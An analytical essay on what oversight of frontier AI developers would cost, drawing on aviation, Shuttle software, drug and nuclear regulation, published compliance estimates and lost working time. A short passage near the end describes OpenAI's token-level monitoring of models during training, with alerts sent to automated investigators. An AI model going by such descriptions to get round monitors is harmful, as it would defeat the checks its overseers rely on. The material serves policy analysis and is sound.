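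Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, new flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The House transportation committee's final report of September 2020 blamed Boeing for its design assumptions and for withholding information, and the FAA for its oversight. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to react when the software activated without cause, and judged the outcome catastrophic. Several Boeing employees with authority delegated by the FAA knew about the result, and none told the agency.

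The committee also published a 2016 Boeing survey of the employees with this authority. Of those who answered, 39% had felt undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. In 2021 the Transportation Department's inspector general reported that FAA engineers had not fully understood MCAS, partly because Boeing had presented it as a modification of an existing system.

Boeing had many checkers, some of whom knew the decisive fact, and neither inquiry attributed the crashes simply to a lack of them. But the checkers depended on Boeing for their pay and promotion, and the 45 officials who didn't could act only on the information that reached them. Congress responded in December 2020 by giving the FAA a say in who receives delegated authority and by penalising managers who interfere with those people. The saving from delegation also looks small beside the roughly $20 billion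 that the crashes cost Boeing in compensation, lost business and other expenses.

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes adapting aircraft certification to AI models trained with more than a set amount of computing. A developer would need authorisation before training. While the model trained, the regulator would list the requirements for release and the developer would plan an experiment for each one. The developer could release the finished model only if it passed. In support, the proposal cites American commercial aviation's record of two deaths since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year. That count excludes the two 737 MAX crashes, which happened abroad, and predates the January 2025 collision over Washington, which killed 67 people.

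### Space Shuttle software

The closest real case to one inspector per designer was a contractor's team in Houston that wrote the Space Shuttle's flight control software. According to Charles Fishman's 1996 *Fast Company* article *They Write the Right Stuff*, the team had 260 people and a budget of $35 million a year, and maintained a program of 420,000 lines.

The group divided its technical staff into similar numbers of programmers and verifiers, with separate managers. The verifiers tried to break the code with simulated flights, and the programmers tried to leave them no errors to find. This rivalry led programmers to hold their own formal inspections before handing over code, and the group came to find 85% of its errors before official testing began. It recorded why each line had changed and how each error had arisen, then fixed whatever step in its process had let the error through.

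The last three versions before Fishman's article had one known error each, and the last 11 had 17 between them. Fishman estimated that commercial programs of similar complexity would have about 5,000 errors. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the Shuttle Challenger, had also praised the software checks, though he condemned how NASA managed the engines and booster rockets. He noted that managers had recently suggested cutting back the tests because they were elaborate and expensive, and he urged NASA to resist.

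Checking at this ratio probably came close to doubling the cost of the software itself. Almost all of the group's budget must have gone on people, so the labour share was near 1, and one verifier per programmer gives a cost multiplier of nearly 2. But NASA was spending about $3 billion a year on the Shuttle, and the whole software group took little more than 1% of that, so the verifiers would have added about half a per cent to the cost of the programme. Spending on rockets and launch pads made the cost of checking small relative to NASA's total, and spending on computing does the same for a frontier developer. The effect is weaker for the developer, since labour may be as much as 35% of Anthropic's development spending.

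The group with this ratio also worked unusually slowly. To upgrade the software to use satellite navigation, it changed 6,366 lines of code, and the specification for that change ran to 2,500 pages. The specification for the whole program was about 40,000 pages long. Verifiers had a written statement of what the code should do and time to check the code against it.

The Shuttle group's verifiers would not count as inspectors under most of the AI proposals, because they worked for the same contractor as the programmers. Boeing's delegated employees also worked for the company they were checking. The Shuttle arrangement succeeded anyway, but it gave verifiers their own managers and rewarded them for finding faults. NASA, as the customer, also wanted the faults found, and the contractor did not have airlines waiting for delivery, as Boeing did.

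### Drugs

In drug regulation, the cost of employing reviewers is separate from the cost of producing the evidence they review. The modern system followed a disaster in 1937, when a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. The maker had tested its flavour, appearance and smell. *Certified Safe* recounts that a 1938 law required companies to submit evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug, and that amendments in 1962 also required trials to show that the drug works.

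A company that applied to sell a new drug in fiscal 2026 paid the FDA about $4.7 million if the application included clinical data. Thomas Moore and colleagues estimated in *BMJ Open* in 2020 that the main trials behind a newly approved drug cost a median of $48 million, about ten times the fee. Those trials are only the last stage of development, and Olivier Wouters and colleagues estimated in *JAMA* the same year that bringing a drug to market cost a median of $985 million, including failed projects and the cost of capital. The fee is about half a per cent of that total.

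The application fee understates the cost of review, because it brings in only about a fifth of what companies pay under the programme. Annual fees on approved products supply the rest. Together, the fees come to about $23 million per application, which is still less than half the cost of the main trials and about 2% of the cost of development. If an FDA employee costs $350,000 a year, $23 million would pay for 60 to 70 years of one person's work, some of it spent monitoring drugs already on sale.

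Companies would run some of the trials without a law, since doctors and insurers want to know whether a drug works, so only part of the gap between the fee and the trial bill is a cost of regulation. The gap still shows that counting officials can miss most of the expense of a rule that puts the burden of proof on the developer. Hibbard's licence and *Certified Safe* would both put it there. An AI regulator with a hundred employees could be very expensive to satisfy if it asked for experiments that used a tenth of a project's computing.

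### The case for continuous supervision of AI companies

Unlike most industries, nuclear power and banking have officials who follow one site or company all year. Peter Wills argues in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025) that AI needs supervision too. Supervisors would choose what information to ask for, and could delay, modify or stop a model's release.

Discretion matters because a developer that knows which tests an auditor will run can prepare for them. A supervisor can ask for the records of an unexpected experiment, speak to the person who ran it, or have it repeated. Supervisors who stay with one company also learn how it makes decisions and which people to ask. An annual auditor has to spend part of each visit relearning this.

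Timing is another reason. Developers concentrate their safety tests around a model's release, but they may already have used the model for months to write code and run experiments for its successor. If the model behaves dangerously or is stolen during that time, an inspection tied to the release comes too late. Banks present a similar problem, because a bank that appears sound can become insolvent in days.

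A regulator can afford such close attention only when there are few companies and an accident would do great harm. Between three and six American companies work at the frontier, fewer than the eight banks in the Fed's top tier. A team of 20 at The Future Society's daily rate would cost about $13 million a year, or about 0.03% of Anthropic's annual costs at the pace of its first nine months of 2026. Six such teams would need 120 people and cost about $80 million a year. If cheaper computing brought dozens of developers to a dangerous level, the regulator would have to limit full teams to some of them.

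British bank supervisors mostly work from their own offices, while some American examiners have desks in the banks. AI developers could send inspectors most documents, test results and logs, but inspectors should probably examine a model's internal workings on the developer's premises, because every extra copy of the model could be stolen. Even a supervisor who works on site depends on employees to say which of thousands of documents matter, and employees can keep conversations off the record. Supervisors who work with a company for a long time may also come to see things as it does.

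The hardest objection to answer is that bank and nuclear supervisors have something to measure against. Banks must hold capital in proportion to their risks, and nuclear engineers estimate how likely a reactor core is to suffer damage. No accepted equivalent exists for frontier models. Supervisors could still find out that a developer had skipped a test, ignored a warning or misreported a result. They would find it much harder to tell whether a careful developer that did everything it promised had built a safe model. That might take far more than 20 people, and it isn't clear that any number would be enough.

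### What carries over to AI

The table applies each ratio to Anthropic's workforce of about 5,300. Several of the cost shares rest on the assumed salaries given above.

| Who checks | Checkers per person checked | Same ratio at Anthropic | Who pays | Share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident nuclear inspectors | 1 per 250–400 | 13–21 | Plant owners | Included in the next row |
| All NRC reactor safety staff | 1 per 22–35 | 150–240 | Plant owners | Just under 3% of generating cost |
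| Fed bank teams, 2014 | At most about 1 per 6,000 | 1 | Banks | About 0.01% at JPMorgan |
| FAA office for Boeing | 1 per 1,300 | 4 | Taxpayers | Under 0.1% of airliner revenue |
| Boeing's delegated employees | 1 per 40 | 130 | Boeing | About 0.5% of airliner revenue |
| Shuttle software verifiers | About 1 per 1 | 5,300 | NASA | About half of the software budget, 0.5% of the Shuttle's |
| FDA drug reviewers | No comparable count | – | Drug companies | About 2% of development cost, without trials |

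Regulators could easily apply the nuclear model's permanent resident inspectors and fees to a handful of rich AI companies. Its ratio of inspectors to staff is a less reliable guide. Most of the 500 to 800 people at a nuclear plant run and maintain a reactor whose design the NRC approved long ago, and the residents check that they keep to it, whereas AI developers are still changing their designs. Banks are more like AI developers in this respect, because their business changes daily and outsiders struggle to understand it. But a small team of bank supervisors can rely on the bank's thousands of internal controllers. An AI developer would need a strong safety staff of its own before 20 supervisors could work in the same way.

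If a government delegated inspection to developers' employees, as the FAA does, it would not have to hire people who can judge frontier models, but those people would stay on the developer's payroll, as at Boeing. The Shuttle's separate chains of command would be easy to copy, but its error record would not be, because no 40,000-page document specifies what a language model should do in each situation, and nobody writes the model's behaviour line by line. A licensing authority could adopt the rule from drug regulation that the applicant supplies the evidence, but drug trials test a fixed compound for a stated use, while customers find new uses for a model after its release.

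The claim that effective oversight needs many inspectors per designer is therefore wrong for the kind of supervision that banks and nuclear plants receive, where one official for every 20 workers is a high figure. The claim is much more plausible for Hibbard's embedded inspectors, who would have to be convinced of each design decision. Their work would be closer to that of the Shuttle verifiers.

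Copying the share of costs that an industry spends on regulation would give a very different number of inspectors from copying its ratio of inspectors to employees. Anthropic spends about ten times as much per employee as a nuclear plant does, mainly because of its computing. A fee at the nuclear industry's share, just under 3%, would have raised about $970 million from Anthropic alone in the first nine months of 2026, which is the NRC's budget for a full year. At The Future Society's cost per inspector, that money would have paid for nearly 2,000 inspectors over those months, more than one for every three employees.

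## Compliance costs compared with AI research and development spending

Nuclear plant owners pay their regulator a little under 3% of the cost of generating power. Published estimates for frontier AI are mostly lower, between 0.07% and 2% of the cost of building a model. They mainly cover direct compliance costs, which are spending on the inspectors, audits, tests, documents and fees that rules require. None includes the cost of placing inspectors in design teams, which Hibbard wanted. The best-known higher figure, 17%, comes from a European study of much smaller products.

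### Estimates for frontier models

The most detailed estimate of compliance costs came from The Future Society in December 2023. It estimated the cost of Article 28b, a set of duties the European Parliament proposed for developers of general-purpose models, because this was the most demanding text under negotiation. Developers would have to test their models with help from independent experts, write technical documentation, and run a quality management system, which is a set of written procedures for controlling how a company builds and checks its products.

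The Future Society assumed that five extra employees would spend three months on internal tests of a model trained with 10^24 operations. Two are researchers who attack the model to find weaknesses, at about €425,000 a year each, and three are operations or legal staff at €200,000 each. Their time costs about €362,500. It also assumed that each tenfold increase in training compute makes this work a third longer, so the cost reaches €644,000 at 10^26 operations.

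For outside evaluation, experts and supporting staff cost about €62,000 a month, and a flat €30,000 covers the evaluators' other expenses. The flat fee is based on what companies pay for safety assessments of other products, from €4,500 for low-voltage equipment to €55,000 for construction products. An ordinary evaluation lasts one month, and a stringent one, for the largest models, lasts three. The calculation assumes that one in ten of the smallest models and nine in ten of the largest fail and need a second evaluation. Including these repeats, outside evaluation costs €101,000 for the smallest model and €410,000 for the largest. Documents and the quality system add €360,000 regardless of the model's size.

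The total compliance cost is about €820,000 (1.34% of the investment) for a model trained with 10^24 operations and €1.4 million (0.07%) for one trained with 10^26. The percentage falls because investment grows 33-fold between the two models, while the compliance cost less than doubles.

The Future Society called its figure an upper bound and used it to argue for stricter rules. Its staffing estimate is generous, since it used San Francisco salaries and counted the five employees on top of the developer's existing testers. But its estimate for internal tests covers only salaries and leaves out computing. One per cent of Anthropic's development computing in the first half of 2026 came to about $59 million, roughly 40 times the total compliance cost for the largest model. Compliance would also rise from 0.22% to 0.7% of GPT-4's budget if that budget included only a quarter of the hardware cost.

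Claudia Wilson of the Center for AI Policy, an American group that favoured mandatory safety tests, estimated in *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety* (2024) that a high-quality set of tests before release would cost about $235,000. The tests would include attacks on the model, automated question sets, and studies of how much the model helps people carry out a dangerous task. Wilson compared this sum with the cost of training alone. It is 0.12% of the $191 million that Google's Gemini reportedly cost to train, and 0.3% of the $78 million for GPT-4. Wilson described this as back-of-the-napkin arithmetic and did not itemise the $235,000.

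Scott Alexander used much larger numbers in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a December 2025 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The post considers California's and New York's laws and a similar federal proposal, which mostly require the largest developers to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and report the results. Alexander based the cost of the tests on the annual budgets of two nonprofits that already test models, which he put at $5 million for METR and $15 million for Apollo Research. He raised the total to $25 million because a large company would pay higher salaries. He expected OpenAI's next big model, GPT-6, to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion to train, so the tests would add at most 0.1%.

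Alexander then asked people who work at AI laboratories whether this seemed right. They told him that most of the cost would come from complexity, personnel and delay, and suggested a figure ten times his $25 million, or 1% of training costs. He allowed perhaps another 1% for outside audits and a way to verify where chips are, which he expected safety advocates to ask for next. The insiders' 1% is a guess, but it is the only one of these estimates meant to include disruption as well as direct expenses.

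Wilson and Alexander both put the cost of tests at roughly 0.1% of the cost of a training run, but only because two large differences between their estimates nearly cancel. Alexander's figure for tests is about 100 times Wilson's, and his figure for the training run is about 130 times Wilson's figure for Gemini. Wilson's test cost would be 0.001% of Alexander's training cost, and Alexander's test cost would be 13% of Wilson's figure for Gemini.

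### The European figure of 17%

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it published a supporting study by the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) and two consultancies. DataGuidance's *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%* reports the study's main estimate, that compliance would cost 17% of total investment in AI. The estimate is based on an example product that costs €170,000 to develop and €29,277 a year to keep compliant.

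The Commission wrote those rules for "high-risk" products such as medical devices and some systems for managing workers. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that such products made up 5–15% of the European AI market. They also noted that the proposal did not class foundation models, the general-purpose systems that frontier developers build, as high-risk. The 17% figure therefore did not reflect a frontier developer's obligations.

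The 17% figure doesn't scale up either. Much of the work consists of writing documents, keeping records and checking procedures, and these tasks don't take 1,000 times as long when a product costs 1,000 times as much. An annual bill of €29,277 would be 0.006% of The Future Society's figure for GPT-4's budget. Applying 17% to all of Anthropic's costs in the first nine months of 2026 would give $5.9 billion. At The Future Society's daily rate, that would pay for nearly 12,000 full-time inspectors over those months, more than two for each Anthropic employee.

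Even for small products, people disagreed about the cost of compliance, mainly over whether to count the quality management system. CEPS (2021) estimated that a company without one would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set it up and €71,400 a year to maintain it, but stressed that companies that already had one would pay less. The Commission left this cost out of its assessment. Its staff explained that most companies making AI systems already had a quality management system, so counting the cost would be "misleading", according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, included the cost for some businesses and calculated that the rules would cost European companies €10.9 billion a year by 2025.

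Wages were another point of dispute. The Commission's method used one standard hourly wage, and Axel Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, doubted that a company could find qualified people at that wage, because AI developers and compliance specialists both command large premiums. A 2025 study by the German AI Association, which The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* cites, puts the annual cost at €300,000, ten times the Commission's figure, with about two-thirds of it for certification and the rest for staff. That could be a serious burden for a small firm, but it is less than a thousandth of 1% of what Anthropic spends in a year.

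### What frontier developers spend on research and development

*From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, Second Thoughts' review of the industry in the second quarter of 2026, describes developing a leading model as a multi-billion-dollar project that only five companies have been able to afford. Two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI, now have financial accounts that allow a closer estimate of the cost.

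Anthropic spent about $9.1 billion on development computing and its whole payroll in the first half of 2026, or $18 billion a year. This is a rough measure of its development spending. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, computing costs for the first nine months were $14.4 billion higher than a year earlier, a rise of 329%. That implies a total of about $18.8 billion, including about $9.8 billion in the third quarter. If two-thirds of that quarter's computing went to development, as in the first half, Anthropic's development spending had reached a rate of about $33 billion a year by September.

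Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing in 2025, including the cost of serving customers, according to a *Wall Street Journal* figure that Mowshowitz quotes. A compliance cost that stayed the same in dollars would thus have fallen by more than half as a share of spending in under two years.

OpenAI spent $19.2 billion on research and development in 2025, and its computing bill has been roughly tripling each year, so the figure for 2026 is probably much larger. Google DeepMind's spending is harder to assess because Alphabet, Google's parent company, does not report it separately. Alphabet spent $49.3 billion on research and development in 2024, but this covers everything from search to self-driving cars, so it is only an upper limit on what DeepMind spent that year.

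### The choice of denominator

Alexander compared the cost of tests with the cost of a single training run, and newer information suggests that such runs are much cheaper than he thought. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, and many used far fewer. The Chinese technology site IT之家 also reported this in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

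A run of 10^26 operations would cost roughly $140 million in chip rental. This assumes a data-centre chip that can perform 10^15 operations per second, manages 40% of that in practice, and rents for $2 an hour, so the run would take about 69 million chip-hours. At the same price, $25 billion would buy about 180 times as many operations. Alexander was writing about OpenAI and Kaplan about Anthropic, so GPT-6 may have needed far more operations than a typical Claude model. Still, $25 billion no longer looks like a safe estimate for one run.

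Alexander's $25 million would be 18% of the cost of a $140 million final training run, but that run is only a small part of the cost of producing a model. Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on development computing in six months, enough for more than 40 runs of that size. Besides final runs, the money paid for experiments, failed attempts, further training and Anthropic's own use of Claude.

The table divides the same $25 million by several amounts.

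| Compared with | Amount | Share taken by $25 million |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's training, as Wilson prices it | $78 million | 32% |
| One run of 10^26 operations on rented chips | $140 million | 18% |
| FRONTIER Act spending threshold, per year | $3.3 billion | 0.75% |
| Anthropic, all computing, 2025 | $7.3 billion | 0.34% |
| Anthropic, a year's development at the pace of January–June 2026 | $18 billion | 0.14% |
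| OpenAI, research and development, 2025 | $19.2 billion | 0.13% |
| GPT-6's training, as Alexander guessed it | $25 billion | 0.10% |
| Anthropic, a year's operating costs at the pace of July–September 2026 | $70 billion | 0.04% |
| Anthropic, all purchase and lease commitments | $895 billion | 0.003% |

The same testing cost produces shares that differ by a factor of more than 10,000, depending on the spending figure used as the denominator. A writer can therefore make testing look ruinous by dividing by the cost of the final run, or trivial by dividing by the commitments.

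Neither comparison is good. The cost of the final run leaves out most of the work that produces the model, and inspectors would examine that work too. The computing commitments stretch into the 2030s, while the testing costs cover one year, and much of the computing will serve customers. Operating costs are also too broad. Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* reports that they reached $17.5 billion in the third quarter, but this includes sales, marketing and the cost of running Claude for paying users. Operating costs are useful for judging whether a company can find the money, but less useful for judging how much harder the rule makes it to develop a model.

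The cost of a licence or inspection regime that applies to a whole company is best compared with the company's annual development spending. For both Anthropic and OpenAI, $25 million is a little over 0.1% of that spending. Alexander's percentage was about right because his price for one training run is close to what a leading developer spends on development in a year.

A fixed cost takes the largest share of the budget at the smallest company a rule covers. The July text of the FRONTIER Act used $10 billion of AI spending over 36 months as one of its tests for the largest developers. A company just over that line would spend about $3.3 billion a year, and the same $25 million would be 0.75% of that. If the real cost were $250 million, as Alexander's sources implied for a $25 billion run, the share would be 7.5%. But the sources gave their answer as a percentage, and complexity and personnel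 costs probably grow with company size, so 1% may be the better estimate for the smaller company too.

Setting the threshold in operations instead of dollars can remove the cost altogether. Heim and Koessler describe two such rules. The AI Act requires developers of models above 10^25 operations to notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump has since revoked, required companies to report their plans, security measures and test results for models above 10^26. By Kaplan's account, most of Anthropic's 2026 models would have fallen below 10^26, so the company would have had no compliance costs for them under a rule that still used that threshold.

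Heim and Koessler favoured counting only the main training run, partly because later training usually used about 1% as much compute, and at most 14% in the cases they knew of. Later training now improves models considerably. IT之家 reports Kaplan's comparison of three versions of Claude Sonnet that were almost equally good at predicting text after the main run, but scored 130, 133 and 140 in turn on a general index of ability. As more spending goes to experiments and later training, the size of the main run becomes a poorer guide to what a developer can afford. A spending threshold like the FRONTIER Act's avoids this problem, but would miss a dangerous model made cheaply.

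### What developers would spend without a law

Only work that a developer would not otherwise do counts as a cost of regulation. Anthropic already lets some outsiders examine its work. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that the company invited METR to study the speed of its progress, gave it test scores for unreleased models, and let it interview researchers. METR concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as fast as a year before. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that METR was completely free to form its own conclusions, although Anthropic removed a lot of commercially sensitive material before publication. Anthropic has also promised to accept embedded evaluators under a separate arrangement.

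This work adds to Anthropic's costs because its employees have to prepare data, sit through interviews and decide what to remove. A law requiring the same access would raise costs most for companies that now give outsiders no access, which are also the ones a regulator would most want to inspect.

Developers' current spending on safety testing is difficult to determine because their accounts group it with other research. In July 2023 OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, but *Fortune* reported in May 2024 that the team responsible had never received close to that amount. The pledge suggests that OpenAI's leaders once thought safety research worth a far larger share than any published estimate of compliance cost. The episode also shows why economists should be cautious about subtracting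 voluntary work from the cost of a law. If a company could drop the work at any time, a law permanently requiring it would impose a real cost in the years when the company would otherwise have dropped it.

Government pressure makes the baseline even less clear. The White House has asked frontier developers to hire external auditors, but no statute requires them to. If an analyst treats those audits as voluntary, a later law requiring them will add very little cost. That estimate is correct for the later law, but it understates the total cost of oversight to the companies. The Commission faced the same choice when it left quality systems out of its assessment of the AI Act. The omission made sense for companies that already had such systems, but the Center for Data Innovation's objection was reasonable for the rest.

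A project's feasibility depends more on the total cost of safety work than on the cost a law adds, because the developer must pay for all of it, including the work it would have done anyway. The added cost matters when judging whether a particular law is worth passing. The Future Society estimated the added cost, counting only duties that Article 28b would have introduced, while Wilson priced a complete set of tests, including those that developers already ran.

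### What public evaluators cost

The budgets of government bodies that test frontier models are another guide to the cost of oversight. The US body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. The draft that Trahan and Obernolte released in June 2026 would have authorised $100 million a year for it from fiscal 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The centre would evaluate AI systems, monitor progress and write voluntary standards, so only part of the money would pay for tests.

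The UK AI Security Institute had a budget of about £66 million a year in 2025. The European Union's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, started in 2024 with €46.5 million, some of it for promoting the use of AI. Adding the sum proposed for CAISI brings the three budgets to roughly $240 million a year. Anthropic's operating costs were about $190 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so the company spent as much in 30 hours as the three bodies would in a year.

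Taxpayers fund these bodies, but a government could charge developers instead, as the NRC charges reactor owners. If six American companies split CAISI's $100 million equally, each would pay about $17 million, or 0.09% of what Anthropic would spend on development in a year at its early 2026 pace. NRC fees are about 30 times as large a share of what reactor owners spend on generating power.

These budgets are what governments have chosen to pay, which may be well below the cost of effective inspection. At The Future Society's daily rate, $100 million would pay for about 150 inspectors, with nothing left for computing. That is 25 for each of six companies, similar to the Fed's teams at large banks. This would be enough for continuous supervision if the centre did nothing else, but all 150 together would be fewer than one inspector for every ten designers at a single company the size of Anthropic.

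A testing body's budget can also understate the cost of testing. METR's spending, on which Alexander partly based his $25 million figure, leaves out the free access to models and computing that developers have given it for some of its work. CAISI and its British counterpart likewise depend on the companies' engineers to set up access and answer questions.

### How far to trust the estimates

Most of the people who produced these numbers had a view about the rules. The Future Society and Wilson wanted stricter obligations, Alexander is sympathetic to AI safety laws, and the Center for Data Innovation opposed the European proposal. Official estimates have different problems, which Will Rinehart examined for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that generally favours light regulation.

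Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, examined a rule the Commerce Department proposed under Biden's executive order. It would have required companies with very large models or computing clusters to report to the department every quarter. Officials estimated that between zero and 15 companies would have to report and that this would take 5,000 hours a year in total. Rinehart divided the hours by 15 to get 333 per company. Trade associations told the department that 5,000 hours was far too low, and the head of one technology company estimated that the reports could cost a business between $570,000 and $815,500 a year.

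For a second opinion, Rinehart asked three language models to estimate the first-year hours as if they were compliance officers. ChatGPT's estimate was 280 hours, Grok's was 380 and Claude's was 1,140. Rinehart also had the models estimate the hours for two California rules on personal data and automated decisions. For a risk assessment that officials expected to take 120 hours, Claude and Grok gave estimates between 400 and 580 hours, and ChatGPT between 90 and 250. All three models gave much higher estimates for later years than the officials did.

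Rinehart concluded that governments systematically underestimate the burden. The answers on the reporting rule only weakly support this, because two of the three models came within about 16% of the official figure. Dividing the official total among 15 companies also affects the comparison as much as the choice of model does. If only five companies had been large enough to report, the same total would have come to 1,000 hours each, close to Claude's answer. The models can produce a plausible list of tasks, but their estimates weren't based on observing a company do the work, so when they differ from the official figure, the exercise can't show which is closer to the truth.

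A 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office, which Rinehart cites, provides firmer evidence. It examined 200 official estimates of paperwork and found that 76 never converted the hours into money. One estimate was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours. Agencies often relied on the judgement of individual staff and rarely checked the result afterwards. Because the errors run in both directions, they are a reason to allow a wide margin around every figure more than to raise them all. California's law on frontier developers has been in force since January 2026, so a regulator could now ask companies how long they spent on the reports and safety framework it requires.

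Errors in estimating staff hours have little effect on a frontier developer's total compliance cost. Suppose Anthropic released ten models a year, and each cost as much to bring into compliance as the largest model in The Future Society's estimates. That would come to about $15 million. A permanent team of 20 supervisors would add $13 million, and tests that used 1% of development computing would add about $119 million at the early 2026 rate of spending. The total would be $147 million, or 0.8% of a year's development spending. Claude's estimate for the reporting rule was 3.4 times the official one. If the $15 million and $13 million staff costs were too low by the same factor, the total would rise only to 1.2% of development spending.

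An error in the allowance for computing would matter far more. If the tests needed 10% of development computing instead of 1%, the bill would exceed $1.2 billion, or 6.7% of development spending. That is about three and a half times the cost of embedding one inspector for every ten Anthropic employees at The Future Society's daily rate. Rinehart's comparison and The Future Society's budget both measure people's time, and neither indicates how much computing an inspector will ask for.

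## The cost of delay and lost working time

Besides the bills for inspectors' wages and computing for tests, oversight has an unbilled cost, because a developer still pays its designers and cloud suppliers on days when oversight keeps them from working. People at AI laboratories told Scott Alexander to allow 1% of training costs for regulation instead of 0.1%, and most of the difference was meant to cover such losses.

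### The dispute over hidden costs

Rohit Krishnan agreed with much of Alexander's post but objected to this part in Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*. He argues that adding up what evaluators cost would work only if their job were separate from everyone else's, and he thinks no organisation works like that. He says designers have to coordinate with the evaluators, and this "coordination friction" means the company tries fewer ideas in a given time.

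Krishnan's example is Facebook's legal department, which he puts at about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 people. That is 2.5% of the workforce, but he says the department strains the business by far more than that, though he gives no figure for the strain. When a reader questioned the headcount, he said he had estimated it from about 500 lawyers in 2018, a later doubling, and an allowance for other staff. He also granted that Facebook presumably thinks its lawyers prevent enough trouble to justify the slowdown.

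Alexander answered in the comments that he had already allowed for friction when he multiplied his estimate by ten to cover "complexity, personnel, and delay", so raising it again would count the same cost twice. Krishnan replied, also on Strange Loop Canon, that he was happy to accept 1–2% as an insider's view of the extra cost. But he said Alexander was treating friction as a tax, while Krishnan saw it as a structural limit on speed, whose effect could be much larger.

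Alexander is right about the double counting, but the insiders' 1% was a guess at the cost of laws much lighter than Hibbard's licence. One per cent of a working year is about two days, whereas a designer who spent half an hour a day explaining decisions to an embedded inspector would lose 6%. The 1% figure is therefore little help in estimating the time lost to embedded inspection.

Krishnan has a good reason to think the cost could be higher than the number of inspectors suggests, but Facebook's lawyers are weak evidence of how much higher. He also suspects that compliance work would put off the young researchers labs want to hire. A commenter with friends in the field replied that compliance for frontier models is mostly applied research on testing, which people are generally happy to do, though both the commenter and Krishnan were relying only on impressions.

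### Adding lost time to the multiplier

Let f be the friction, as a fraction of working time. In a year, the project then gets through only 1 − f of a year's work, so finishing the same work takes 1 / (1 − f) years. If the computing waits along with the designers, the developer pays for everything throughout, inspectors included:

M = (1 + s × r × k) / (1 − f)

In the GPT-4 budget, the labour share s is 0.09, so one inspector per designer at equal pay adds 9% to the cost. Friction of 10% alone adds 11%, and the two together add 21%.

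But chips can run other experiments while a designer sits in a meeting, and the company can hire more designers to make up the lost hours. Then only the labour cost grows, so 10% friction adds 1% to the GPT-4 budget instead of 11%. Hiring won't help much if the people losing time are a few senior staff whom the company can't replace.

The table applies both assumptions to Anthropic's development spending, using its labour share of 35%.

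| Friction | No inspectors, computing keeps working | No inspectors, computing waits | 1 inspector per 10 designers, computing waits | 1 inspector per designer, computing waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.004 | 1.01 | 1.05 | 1.36 |
| 10% | 1.04 | 1.11 | 1.15 | 1.50 |
| 25% | 1.12 | 1.33 | 1.38 | 1.80 |
| 50% | 1.35 | 2.00 | 2.07 | 2.70 |

At one inspector per ten designers, the inspectors' wages matter less than the time they take up as soon as friction passes about 3%.

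Krishnan's limit on speed fits into the same formula. Suppose a designer works ten days on each step and then waits one day for approval. Friction is 1/11, or 9%. If AI tools cut the step to one day and approval still takes a day, friction rises to 50% and the cost doubles. Something like this may already be happening. At the doubled speed that METR found at Anthropic, the ten-day step takes five days and friction rises from 9% to 17%. An insider's estimate from 2025 could therefore be out of date even if it was right at the time.

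This problem arises only when inspectors have to approve every step. If they approved a few large decisions a year and only watched the rest, faster work would hardly change f.

OpenAI now runs software that checks each token (a short piece of text) that its most capable models produce during training and testing with tools, and passes anything suspicious to automated investigators. The company estimates that this adds 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). If the 20% applied to all the computing in a project that spent 35% of its budget on labour and the rest on computing, it would add 13% to the project's cost. The real figure is lower because much of a developer's computing isn't used to run the monitored models. The monitoring takes up little working time. When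 an alert suggests a serious breach, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is false, and they pause the work only if they can't.

Embedded evaluators could cause more friction than software does. Anthropic and then OpenAI promised them employee-like access, but Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither has fully delivered it. Even a well-meaning company has trade secrets to protect, which makes the access "expensive and annoying" to arrange. Someone has to decide what each evaluator may see, and the people who know enough to do that are often designers.

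### The price of a waiting period

Amodei wants a law that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If everything a developer pays for stood idle during the wait, it would lose 16% of its yearly budget over 60 days or 25% over 90 days. At Anthropic's September 2026 rate of development spending, about $33 billion a year, that would be $5.4 billion or $8.1 billion.

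Designers would keep working with the previous model during the wait, so the developer would lose only the advantage of the new one. Suppose the wait is 60 days and the new model makes research 20% faster. Designers using the old model would do in 60 days what would have taken 50 with the new one, so the developer would lose ten days of work, or less than 3% of a year. If it released four such models a year, it would lose 40 days, or 11%.

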